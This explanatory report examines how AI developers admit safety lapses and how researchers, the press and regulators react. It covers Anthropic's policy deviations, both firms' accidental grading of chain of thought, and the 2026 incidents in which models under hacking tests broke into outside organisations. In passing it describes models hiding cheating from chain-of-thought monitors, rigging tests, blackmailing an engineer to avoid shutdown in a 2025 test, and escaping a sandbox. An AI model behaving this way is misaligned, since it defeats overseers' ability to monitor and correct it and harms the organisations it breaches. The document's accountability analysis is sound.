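# Incentives for and against AI developers publicly admitting their own safety lapses

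## What admitting a safety lapse means and who reacts to it

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish rules for testing those models and limiting the severe risks from them, and they sometimes break those rules. A safety lapse is a developer's failure to follow its own safety rules, or to run its tests, training or security as it intended. An admission is the developer's own public statement that a lapse happened. Outsiders see little of what happens inside these companies, so much of what they know about lapses depends on whether developers admit them. That choice depends partly on what happens to developers that make such admissions.

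Suppose a developer has promised to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. An employee discovers that the latest round finished three days late. The delay caused no harm, and nobody outside the company knows about it. The company must decide whether to publish this, tell a regulator in confidence, or say nothing.

In 2024, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publicly admitted that it had not fully followed its own safety policy. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the company's first review of its compliance and reports that it completed one set of evaluations three days late. A fuller list, quoted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas in *Provision record* (2026), contains two more gaps. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as having it write out its reasoning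 before answering (chain of thought) or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic had also not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish a sixfold safety margin, or "scaling buffer", that the earlier policy mentioned. Anthropic itself judged the risk to be minimal in every instance.

### Four events that coverage runs together

The late tests were a deviation, meaning a lapse in which a developer does not follow its own safety framework. Deviations can be harmless, and this one probably was.

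An incident that affects outsiders is different from the lapse that led to it. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The company had meant the tests to run without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, Irregular, left a connection open. The lapse was the open connection and the missing checks on it, which preceded the break-ins. A lapse and the resulting incident can also come to light at different times. Nine days before Anthropic's report, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's investigation did not show until late August that its own training may have reinforced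 some of the behaviour that led to the breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The threshold for calling something an "incident" also varies. The OECD's monitor of AI harms, in its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), classes the Anthropic case as an incident because the harm was actual, not just possible. US state laws use the term "critical safety incident" for a much narrower set of events, most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic damage.

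A worrying test result is not itself a safety lapse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain long, multi-step hacking operations, a result that OpenAI cited in its disclosure. The result is alarming, but tests are meant to find such capabilities. If readers treat findings like this as admissions of a lapse, they give developers a reason to test less. Similarly, under the state laws, a model's deception of its developer can count as a critical safety incident only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

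A developer may also decide to weaken a commitment. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy set capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and they included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026. In doing so, it changed a rule rather than breaking one. A reader may well think this matters far more for safety than a test that ran three days late, but it is a policy choice, which the developer should defend on its merits.

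Measuring how much developers are penalised for candour requires keeping these events separate. Anthropic's 2024 post admitted deviations from its safety policy and also announced a looser version of it. One lesson the company drew from the deviations was that the policy needed more flexibility. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the new version left practically nothing defined in advance, and wished Anthropic had been more apologetic about weakening it. This complaint was about the new policy, so it shouldn't be counted as punishment for admitting late tests.

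### The documents and the laws

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its most capable models and limiting severe risks from them. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) has chapters on a safety roadmap, on risk reports and their outside review, and on governance. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. An outsider looking for deviations can start by comparing the promises in the framework with the account in the system card of what the developer did for that model.

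Three US states have turned these voluntary documents into legal duties. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, was the first state statute on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (full text in the AGORA archive, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is one that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large one also has yearly revenue above $500 million.

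New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same duties and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Older comparisons of the two states' laws, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, describe the New York law before it was amended.

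The Illinois General Assembly followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, and it also takes effect on January 1, 2027, though the duty to publish a framework starts a year later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), counts it as the third state law built on the same template. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from January 2028, in which the auditor must describe and explain any material deviation. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, also contained an audit duty, but SB 53 passed without one. New York passed an audit duty and then removed it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*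 (2026).

The European Union's instrument is softer in form, because developers choose whether to sign it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, that helps developers meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess whether they have followed their own safety framework and to explain any failure to follow it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying AI Act duties since August 2, 2026.

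In all three states, the attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, so the state can use the developer's public admission of such a failure as evidence.

### Who reacts

Employees usually learn of a lapse first. They form an opinion of how their company handled it, and they can also reveal it themselves. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Regulators come next: the state offices named above, the attorneys general, and in Europe the Commission's AI Office. Courts become involved if somebody sues. Under the New York and Illinois acts, only the state can sue for a violation, though other laws still apply to the same facts.

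Researchers ask for the underlying evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate its three incidents. For an initial eight weeks, METR can read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. OpenAI also brought in METR, along with the safety group Redwood Research. Organisations that grade developers on safety respond more crudely, because they must turn an admission into a score.

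Reporters condense a developer's admission into a headline. The Fortune article by Kahn and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, put the escape, the hacking and the motive of cheating on an evaluation into its headline. The broadcaster PBS, in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, linked Anthropic's report to OpenAI's "rogue models". The insurance trade paper Claims Journal, in *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026), noted new calls for curbs on the technology.

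Customers want to know what to change in their own systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* for these readers. It concluded that two disclosures in nine days do not prove an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. Investors care about the value of the company, but all three state laws exclude a fall in the value of equity from their definition of property damage.

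Rivals have the most mixed motives. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents. It then praised OpenAI for publishing and, in the same passage, listed how its own case differed, including that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw while Claude had gone through an open path.

### When admitting pays

The reactions of all these audiences can go into one comparison. Let A be the cost of admitting a lapse, B the gain in trust from having admitted it, p the chance that the lapse comes out some other way, and E the cost to the developer if it does. Admission costs A − B for certain. Silence costs nothing if the secret holds and E if it breaks, which averages out at p × E. A developer that looks only to its own interest should therefore admit when

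A − B < p × E, or equivalently p > (A − B) / E.

With A = 10, B = 0 and E = 40, admission is the better choice once the chance of exposure passes 25%. The units are arbitrary because only the ratios between the values matter. At a 10% chance of exposure, the average loss is 4 from silence and 10 from admission. The difference of 6 is the disclosure penalty, the extra loss a developer takes by admitting a lapse when another developer with the same lapse stays silent. Raising B to 4 lowers the break-even point to 15%. If B is 0 and exposure does no more damage than admission (E = 10), silence is better unless exposure is certain. So the rule favours admission only where people punish concealment as well as the lapse.

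The same arithmetic applies to telling a regulator in confidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the report brings a loss of 2 but reduces the loss from a later leak from 40 to 25, because the developer can show that it told the regulator.

| Chance of exposure | Silence | Confidential report | Public admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 25% | 10 | 8.25 | 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 14.5 | 10 |

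With these numbers, a developer loses least by staying silent below about 13%, by reporting confidentially between 13% and 32%, and by admitting the lapse publicly above that. Confidential reporting can therefore attract developers that would otherwise have stayed silent, but also some that would have gone public.

Nobody has measured the four quantities for AI developers, but evidence bears on each. Evidence on A includes how researchers, reporters and raters treated past admissions, and the fines and lawsuits to which an admission can contribute. Evidence on B comes from experiments on self-disclosure in other fields and from any ratings that give credit for candour. The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises "increased trust" to developers that sign the Code, but it remains to be seen whether a signatory that reports its own deviations gets the same. Investigations and court cases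 over concealed failures show the size of E, as do the rules against false statements, because a developer that stays silent about a deviation may later have to describe its compliance in a system card. Commenters under the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* disagreed about the effect of those rules. One thought that they make it safest to say as little as possible about catastrophic risk; another answered that the law requires developers to publish risk summaries anyway.

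The evidence so far shows that p varies widely between incidents. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI said whose models were responsible, so by then OpenAI was unlikely to keep its role secret by staying silent. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed nothing, but once it told them on July 27, three days before it published, they could have disclosed what happened themselves. Outside testers can also reveal a lapse. Anthropic noted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute had itself reported a separate incident, from its own testing of a Claude model. A late test has no victim or outside witness, so until the Illinois audits begin, p for such a deviation depends mostly on whether staff disclose it.

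If developers behave roughly as the rule predicts, the public record of admissions will be skewed toward trivial lapses, where A is small, and incidents with outside witnesses, where p is large. It will include few serious lapses that only insiders could see, but that is weak evidence of how often they happen.

The rule also covers only a single developer, and the calculation changes when several share a lapse and each waits to see whether the others disclose it. The rule leaves out benefits to others too. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search that led Anthropic to warn three organisations about break-ins, but OpenAI gained little from that beyond a rival's praise. A developer that considers only A, B, p and E will therefore stay silent in some cases where everyone else would be better off if it spoke.

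## How researchers received admissions of training and evaluation errors

Mainly specialists read a developer's admission that a test ran late or that its training code had a fault. Such lapses have no outside victim, unlike the hacking incidents of July 2026, and developers often describe them in a few lines of a long technical document. The people who respond can usually judge the error for themselves, so their reactions are a fair guide to how an informed audience treats such admissions.

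### Anthropic's first-year review

Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under its safety framework is an early case. Besides the late tests, the missing test techniques and the unproven safety buffer, the review included a fourth shortfall, which Anthropic (2026) describes in its running log of policy changes. The company had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy but had not updated the policy. Anthropic says the old wording left it unclear whether an update was required.

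Anthropic defended its conduct on most of these points. It said, for instance, that it had used the extra three days to improve the tests, and that the replacement tasks measured autonomy better than the placeholders would have. It then changed the policy to address three of the four shortfalls. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, rewrote the ambiguous passage, and added a note about the difficulty of predicting the buffer. For the fourth, the missing techniques, it kept the existing rule and promised to follow it better by keeping track of the gaps.

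Readers on the forum LessWrong argued about the rules. In the thread *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one reader reread the 2023 wording and found it "a bit confusing". The commenter in *Anthropic’s updated Responsible Scaling Policy* who wanted more of an apology also objected that Anthropic had demoted a threshold for autonomous replication to a "checkpoint" without explaining why. If these threads are representative, admitting harmless deviations harmed Anthropic very little in 2024, and loosening the rules in the same post harmed it more.

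### Why developers keep graders away from the chain of thought

The 2026 admissions were about training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt (an "episode" or "trajectory"), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a simple program that checks an answer or another language model that reads the transcript.

Suppose a coding model cannot fix a bug, so it writes in its chain of thought that it will rig the tests to pass, and then does so. A grader that sees only the finished code may miss the cheating and give full marks, but the developer can still find it by reading the chain of thought. A grader that also reads the chain of thought will mark the attempt down. Training then rewards the model for either no longer cheating or no longer writing about it. If the model only stops writing about it, the cheating continues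 and the developer can no longer find it in the chain of thought.

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that a monitor model that read another model's chain of thought caught cheating on coding tasks much better than one that saw only actions and outputs. According to *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), Baker and colleagues showed that training against such a monitor can encourage models to conceal the cheating. OpenAI has also warned that evaluations could overstate a system's safety if models learn to change their reasoning when they know someone is watching.

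Even when nobody has trained on the chain of thought, it is an incomplete record, because models sometimes leave out things that influenced their answers. Damage to it may also be repairable, provided the developer knows about it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar and Bakker, 2026) reports that a further stage of training restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models with degraded chains of thought.

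### Anthropic's repeated errors

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. It accidentally broke that practice with its next models.

The main admission came in April 2026, in a risk report on a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that a technical error had given the code that assigns rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

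Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed the model's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the error had affected the model's ability to keep secrets. One of its tests, SHADE-Arena, measures how often a model completes a secret side task undetected. In transcripts with long chains of thought, the success rate was about 3.8% for this model, up from about 0% for earlier models. The training error is one possible cause, but Anthropic listed others, including that Mythos Preview had learned early in its training from the reasoning transcripts of older Claude models.

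Redwood Research replied critically in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought). It listed the 8% error and two earlier incidents. A separate fault had exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, most of them near the end of training. Before that, graders had seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood argued that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the small Opus 4.6 error. It guessed that somebody could have noticed the larger error in a few hours of work and built a fairly reliable check in a couple of person-weeks, though it called its account of events inside the company wild speculation.

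In the same post, Redwood thanked Anthropic for reporting the errors and urged it to continue. Redwood acknowledged that Anthropic's case for the safety of its models did not rest much on reading their reasoning, so it did not take the errors as typical of the company's safety work. It was worried about later models, where similar errors may be dangerous as well as embarrassing. It argued that if a company cannot be sure that training went to plan, outsiders have less reason to believe its safety assessments.

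Commenters on the forum copy of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* disagreed about whether the exposure mattered. One argued that the reasoning could not have affected the score, because the reward for an office task depends on whether the model did the task, whatever it wrote along the way. Another replied that a grading model would naturally penalise a stated plan to cheat, even if its job was only to judge whether the task was complete. Anthropic's account gives the reply some support, because the code that received the reasoning included preference models (models trained to judge which answers are better) in some cases.

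The errors also continued on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated May 28, mentions in a single sentence that technical errors had again exposed the chain of thought, in roughly 0.1% of episodes. A commenter on Redwood's post gave the figure for the previous model, Opus 4.7, as 7.8%, and pointed out that the drop had no significant effect on secret-task results or on a separate set of monitoring tests. The comparison can't show whether the exposure did little harm or the tests are poor at detecting it, and Opus 4.8 may also have inherited habits from older models.

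### OpenAI's admission

While criticising Anthropic, Redwood applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure. It thought so because OpenAI's models, such as o3, seemed quite willing to write down their intent to misbehave, and because it had heard that some OpenAI staff were working hard on the problem. The next month, in May 2026, OpenAI admitted the same kind of error.

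OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought. When it ran the system over past training, it found that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of trajectories. OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its post before publishing, and Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the evidence in the post.

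OpenAI looked for damage in several ways. It compared scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that could not, and found no easily measurable difference. It also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can work out a model's behaviour from its reasoning, and the score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again saw no effect on the score. Finally, it described experiments in which graders put pressure on the chain of thought. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model, and the pressure still did not change the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded.

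The Redwood reviewer concluded that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have raised about deploying the models. The remaining concern was about rare behaviour. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected trajectories the model mentions a goal of gaining power, and that the grader lowers the score only in those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of all trajectories,

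or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently a slip.) Such a rare penalty would barely move the average grade or the monitorability score, but over a long training run it might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed this or other worrying statements at perhaps 3%.

A small share of a very large training run can still be a lot of training. The comparison of graders could not rule out that seeing the reasoning caused 1% disagreement, because graders that never saw it might disagree 3% of the time from differences in their instructions alone. If the run contained ten trillion tokens (small units of text), as the reviewer roughly guessed, 1% of 1.5% of it would be 1.5 billion tokens. That could exceed the amount in almost any published experiment on how quickly such training damages the chain of thought.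 OpenAI knew the true scale but left it out of its post as commercially sensitive.

The verdict therefore depended partly on how much a reader trusted OpenAI. The reviewer wrote that the post looked very reasonable if one assumed that the missing facts supported OpenAI, but was not convincing at all if one assumed that OpenAI had picked its evidence to persuade. The reviewer was also not fully independent, because the review doubled as an offer to do similar work for other companies, and a group that wants early access to drafts has some reason to be polite. But Redwood's questions led OpenAI to add the most important missing information before it published, which a reviewer without early access could not have achieved.

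### Reading silence as good conduct

For a few weeks, Anthropic had admitted a kind of error that OpenAI had also made but not admitted. During that time, Redwood criticised Anthropic and praised OpenAI, which comes close to showing the disclosure penalty directly. The two cases aren't identical, because the known share at Anthropic was larger and Anthropic had erred more than once. OpenAI may also not have found its own error when Redwood wrote, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI was hiding anything.

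A developer that reports no error may have made none, failed to find one, or found one and kept quiet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 developers have made a certain mistake, and 15 of those 50 find it and publish it. Of the 85 silent developers, 35 have made the mistake, so learning that a developer is silent lowers the chance that it made the mistake only from 50% to about 41%. Silence is good evidence that a developer made no mistake only when the reader knows that it has looked properly and would publish what it found.

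Besides OpenAI's silence, Redwood had some evidence from the frankness of o3's reasoning. But o3 was one older model, and its reasoning could not show what graders had seen while OpenAI trained later ones. A description of the checks OpenAI was running would have told readers more. Readers who simply count admitted errors will also tend to rate the companies that search hardest lower, because a company that scans its old training runs will find faults that a less careful rival misses.

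### What earned credit

Redwood thanked both Anthropic and OpenAI for their openness, but the title of its response to Anthropic still called the company's processes inadequate. Redwood seems to have given more weight to analysis of the errors' consequences. Anthropic had written that it did not know whether its error mattered much, while OpenAI provided comparisons, a retrained model and further experiments, which Redwood said removed most of its concern. Two cases are too few to establish this, especially since OpenAI's known error was also smaller and it had consulted Redwood in advance.

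Repeated errors drew the harshest criticism, and there is a good argument that they should. Redwood suggested that a check of 100 random samples would probably have caught the 8% error. If a share *s* of episodes is faulty, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one faulty episode is 1 − (1 − *s*)^100. The results for the errors described above are as follows.

| Model | Share exposed | Chance that 100 samples include an exposed one |
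|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, earlier error | under 0.01% | under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 0.1% | about 10% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% | over 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that the inspector knows what to look for, but an 8% error that persists across several models still suggests that nobody was checking, whereas a reasonable spot check could miss a 0.1% error. Much of the criticism of Anthropic was therefore for the lapse itself, and a company that stayed silent would have faced it too if the facts had come out. Redwood held OpenAI to the same standard. It repeated its earlier warning about Anthropic's processes and agreed that the warning applied to OpenAI, though it said the new detection system might solve this particular problem.

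Outsiders cannot see what a grader reads during training, so both companies could probably have kept these errors to themselves. A purely self-interested developer would admit such errors only if doing so caused it almost no harm. Both companies admitted theirs, which suggests either that the harm was small or that the people who decided to publish cared about more than the company's interest. The press gave Anthropic's error little prominence. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* mentioned that Anthropic had flagged errors in its training and monitoring, but the headline was about the model's behaviour.

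## How the press and public received the hacking disclosures of 2026

The general press gave little attention to the training errors of early 2026. It gives far more when a developer describes a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. One such story, a year earlier, came from a test in which the company had made no mistake.

### The blackmail test of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. For one test, Anthropic had placed the model in an invented company and given it emails showing that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. When the testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences, it often threatened to expose the affair if the engineer shut it down. The testers had built the scenario to force a choice between manipulation and accepting shutdown.

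In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) wrote that headline writers picked out phrases such as "resorted to blackmail". People on social media also attacked Anthropic over a test in which the model had reported unethical use to the authorities, and some argued that such results make users distrust the model and the company. Goldman welcomed the openness but thought the backlash would probably make other developers less forthcoming. Her examples of reticence were OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a system card and Google's late, thin card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both came before the blackmail headlines, so the headlines can't have caused them.

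Semafor's *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic* concluded later that year that none of Anthropic's disclosures had ruined its reputation, and that they had strengthened its standing as one of the most transparent AI companies. This is one outlet's impression, but it is a reason not to infer lasting damage from a frightening headline. The precedent is limited, though, because the blackmail result came from a test, while the disclosures of July 2026 were about real lapses.

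### Three announcements in two weeks

In July 2026, the public learned that AI models taking hacking tests had broken into real systems. The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16. Hugging Face had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It believed an autonomous AI agent was responsible but did not know whose model the agent was using.

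On July 21 OpenAI announced that the models were its own and called the incident "unprecedented". It wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but did not say when. It acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems by the time the two companies were in contact.

Within a week, Reuters reported that OpenAI had not noticed the attack until after Hugging Face had contained it and contacted the FBI, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. In Security Affairs, Paganini (2026) called this timeline "considerably less flattering" than OpenAI's own disclosure. OpenAI published the missing dates a month later in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A security alert on July 19 had started its investigation, which connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20.

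Anthropic's disclosure followed on July 30. It had begun searching its records of about 141,000 test runs on July 23, two days after OpenAI's post. It saw signs of a problem that day and stopped all its hacking tests, and by July 24 it had identified all three incidents. When it published, it had not yet managed to reach one of the three victims.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First break-in | July 9 (a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal), July 11 (Hugging Face) | April |
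| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | The developer |
| Developer recognised its own role | July 20 | July 24 |
| Developer published | July 21 | July 30 |
| From break-in to recognition | 11 days (9 for Hugging Face) | About 3 months |
| From recognition to publication | 1 day | 6 days |

Anthropic was more candid than OpenAI in one important respect, because it looked for incidents that no victim had reported. But OpenAI published faster once it knew what had happened, and its models' activity went unrecognised for a much shorter time, largely because Hugging Face was monitoring its own systems. A reader who cares mainly about monitoring could reasonably think worse of Anthropic.

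### Headlines, blame and credit

Early headlines about both companies were alarming, and most named the company as the source. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) was among the calmer ones. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* and the German broadcaster DW's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) used stronger language. OpenAI's July 21 post did not use the word "rogue". It said the models were "hyperfocused" on the test and went to extreme lengths, which is close enough that a reporter might choose the word. Critics then held the framing against the company. The media researcher Johannes Klingebiel complained to Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that talk of a model going rogue let OpenAI avoid admitting that it had botched an experiment.

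Anthropic's first day of coverage was little better. Fortune ran two stories about it on July 31. Chan (2026) added in the headline of *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the victims had not noticed. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) was more restrained. Other coverage focused on Anthropic's place in the sequence, as in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms* (2026).

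The coverage differed more in whom it blamed. OpenAI received most of the blame for its own case, and the later headlines were about its slowness, such as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, based on a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI later said it was unaware of the incident for about nine of those days. That is a failure of monitoring and little evidence about its honesty, but a reader could take the headline to mean that OpenAI had kept a secret for ten days.

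Writers spread the blame for Anthropic's incidents more widely. Nolan attributed the open internet connection to a mistake by the testing firm, Irregular, although Anthropic had promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Tom's Hardware also faulted the victims for lax security in the headline of *Anthropic's Claude hacked three real-life companies during security capabilities test*. Anthropic did not face a comparable second wave of stories accusing it of delay, even though its earliest incident was three months old.

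Anthropic may have received gentler treatment because its own post included the awkward dates, which left reporters less to uncover. The post also listed precautions that could have prevented the incidents, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests in real time. But the cases differed in other ways that would produce the same pattern. OpenAI's incident was the first of its kind and did more damage to a well-known company. Anthropic did not name its victims, so none of them was publishing a rival account. These differences make it impossible to say how much of the gentler treatment was due to candour.

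Both companies received explicit credit. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, told Nolan he was encouraged that Anthropic had reviewed its records proactively and published quickly, though he found the apparent lack of real-time monitoring concerning. In TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*, Nathaniel Jones of the security firm Darktrace said OpenAI and Hugging Face deserved credit for investigating together and discussing the matter publicly. In the same article, Ilia Kolochenko of ImmuniWeb dismissed Anthropic's disclosure as an unimpressive marketing move. Anthropic therefore did not reliably earn more praise for searching its own records than OpenAI did for answering for a breach that the victim had already announced.

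### Demands for more detail

Within days of OpenAI admitting responsibility, people with a professional interest in the case were asking for more information, as Forlini (2026) reported on July 24 in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, asked for a transcript and wanted to know how the model had rationalised its behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted a list of 13 points to investigate. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no timetable, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions because the investigation was still under way.

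OpenAI's disclosure became a story in itself. PR Daily, a public-relations trade publication, covered it in *After an AI attacked on its own, OpenAI promises transparency*, whose full headline ended with the word "later". When Hugging Face, the victim, then released a long technical account, OpenAI added a short update to its original post. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) reported that the Hugging Face account ran to 23 pages when printed.

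OpenAI had a fair reason to wait, because early accounts often contain mistakes. Hugging Face had to amend its own report within days to clarify that the models had broken into a customer's application on Modal, not Modal's own infrastructure. But OpenAI also left out some details that would have helped it. Its first post mentioned an unnamed "pre-release" model, which led people to worry that a model involved in the break-in would soon be on sale. A week later OpenAI explained that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release and had since deactivated.

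Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, became more critical over the same period. On July 21 he praised OpenAI's collaboration and said publicly that he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. Days later he asked for the details of the attack and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. By August 7 he was telling a reporter that he did not understand why any leading developer would not monitor its agents constantly.

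OpenAI's fuller account won it some goodwill. Two of its staff described the incident at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, and *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reported that many people were praising the company's candour, though well down in an article about the damage. The late-August report then prompted more criticism. In it, OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and Axios put the warning signs in its headline.

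Reporters therefore learned within days much of what OpenAI had left out, partly from people inside or close to the company. In terms of the break-even rule, p was high even for facts outsiders could not observe directly. A former employee told Forlini that his friends at OpenAI had gone quiet and that the company was worried about further leaks.

### Negligence or advertising

Critics who accepted the same facts disagreed about what kind of failure OpenAI had admitted. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 2026) describes three reactions. Some people were impressed by the models, others were frightened by them, and many security specialists thought the real news was poor engineering. Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, saw a failure of containment in a test that OpenAI had run without its usual safeguards. Jake Williams of IANS Research suspected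 a failure of control in OpenAI's testing lab and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again.

Klonick, a law professor, sided mostly with the engineers. She argued that OpenAI had described its models as too capable to contain when the evidence pointed to an ordinary firm cutting corners. She said the apology "doubles as an advertisement" and noted that OpenAI had enrolled its victim in a programme that gives security teams access to the same kind of models. She warned that lawmakers who accept this framing will write rules for uncontrollable machines and neglect dull but useful measures, such as independent audits of how companies test.

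Others made the charge more bluntly. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's post was a PR announcement first and an admission second. Heather Ceylan, Box's head of information security, thought both companies came out looking suspiciously good. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) collected similar comments from British academics. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has its own reasons to doubt American companies, but it also noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had accused Anthropic earlier in 2026 of "fear-based marketing" for restricting a model that was good at finding security flaws.

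One version of this charge is that OpenAI staged or welcomed the break-in for publicity, which is hard to believe. Hugging Face had called in law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI then had to admit that it had lost control of its test. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, called the idea ridiculous after Bluesky users put it to him. Klonick also rejected it.

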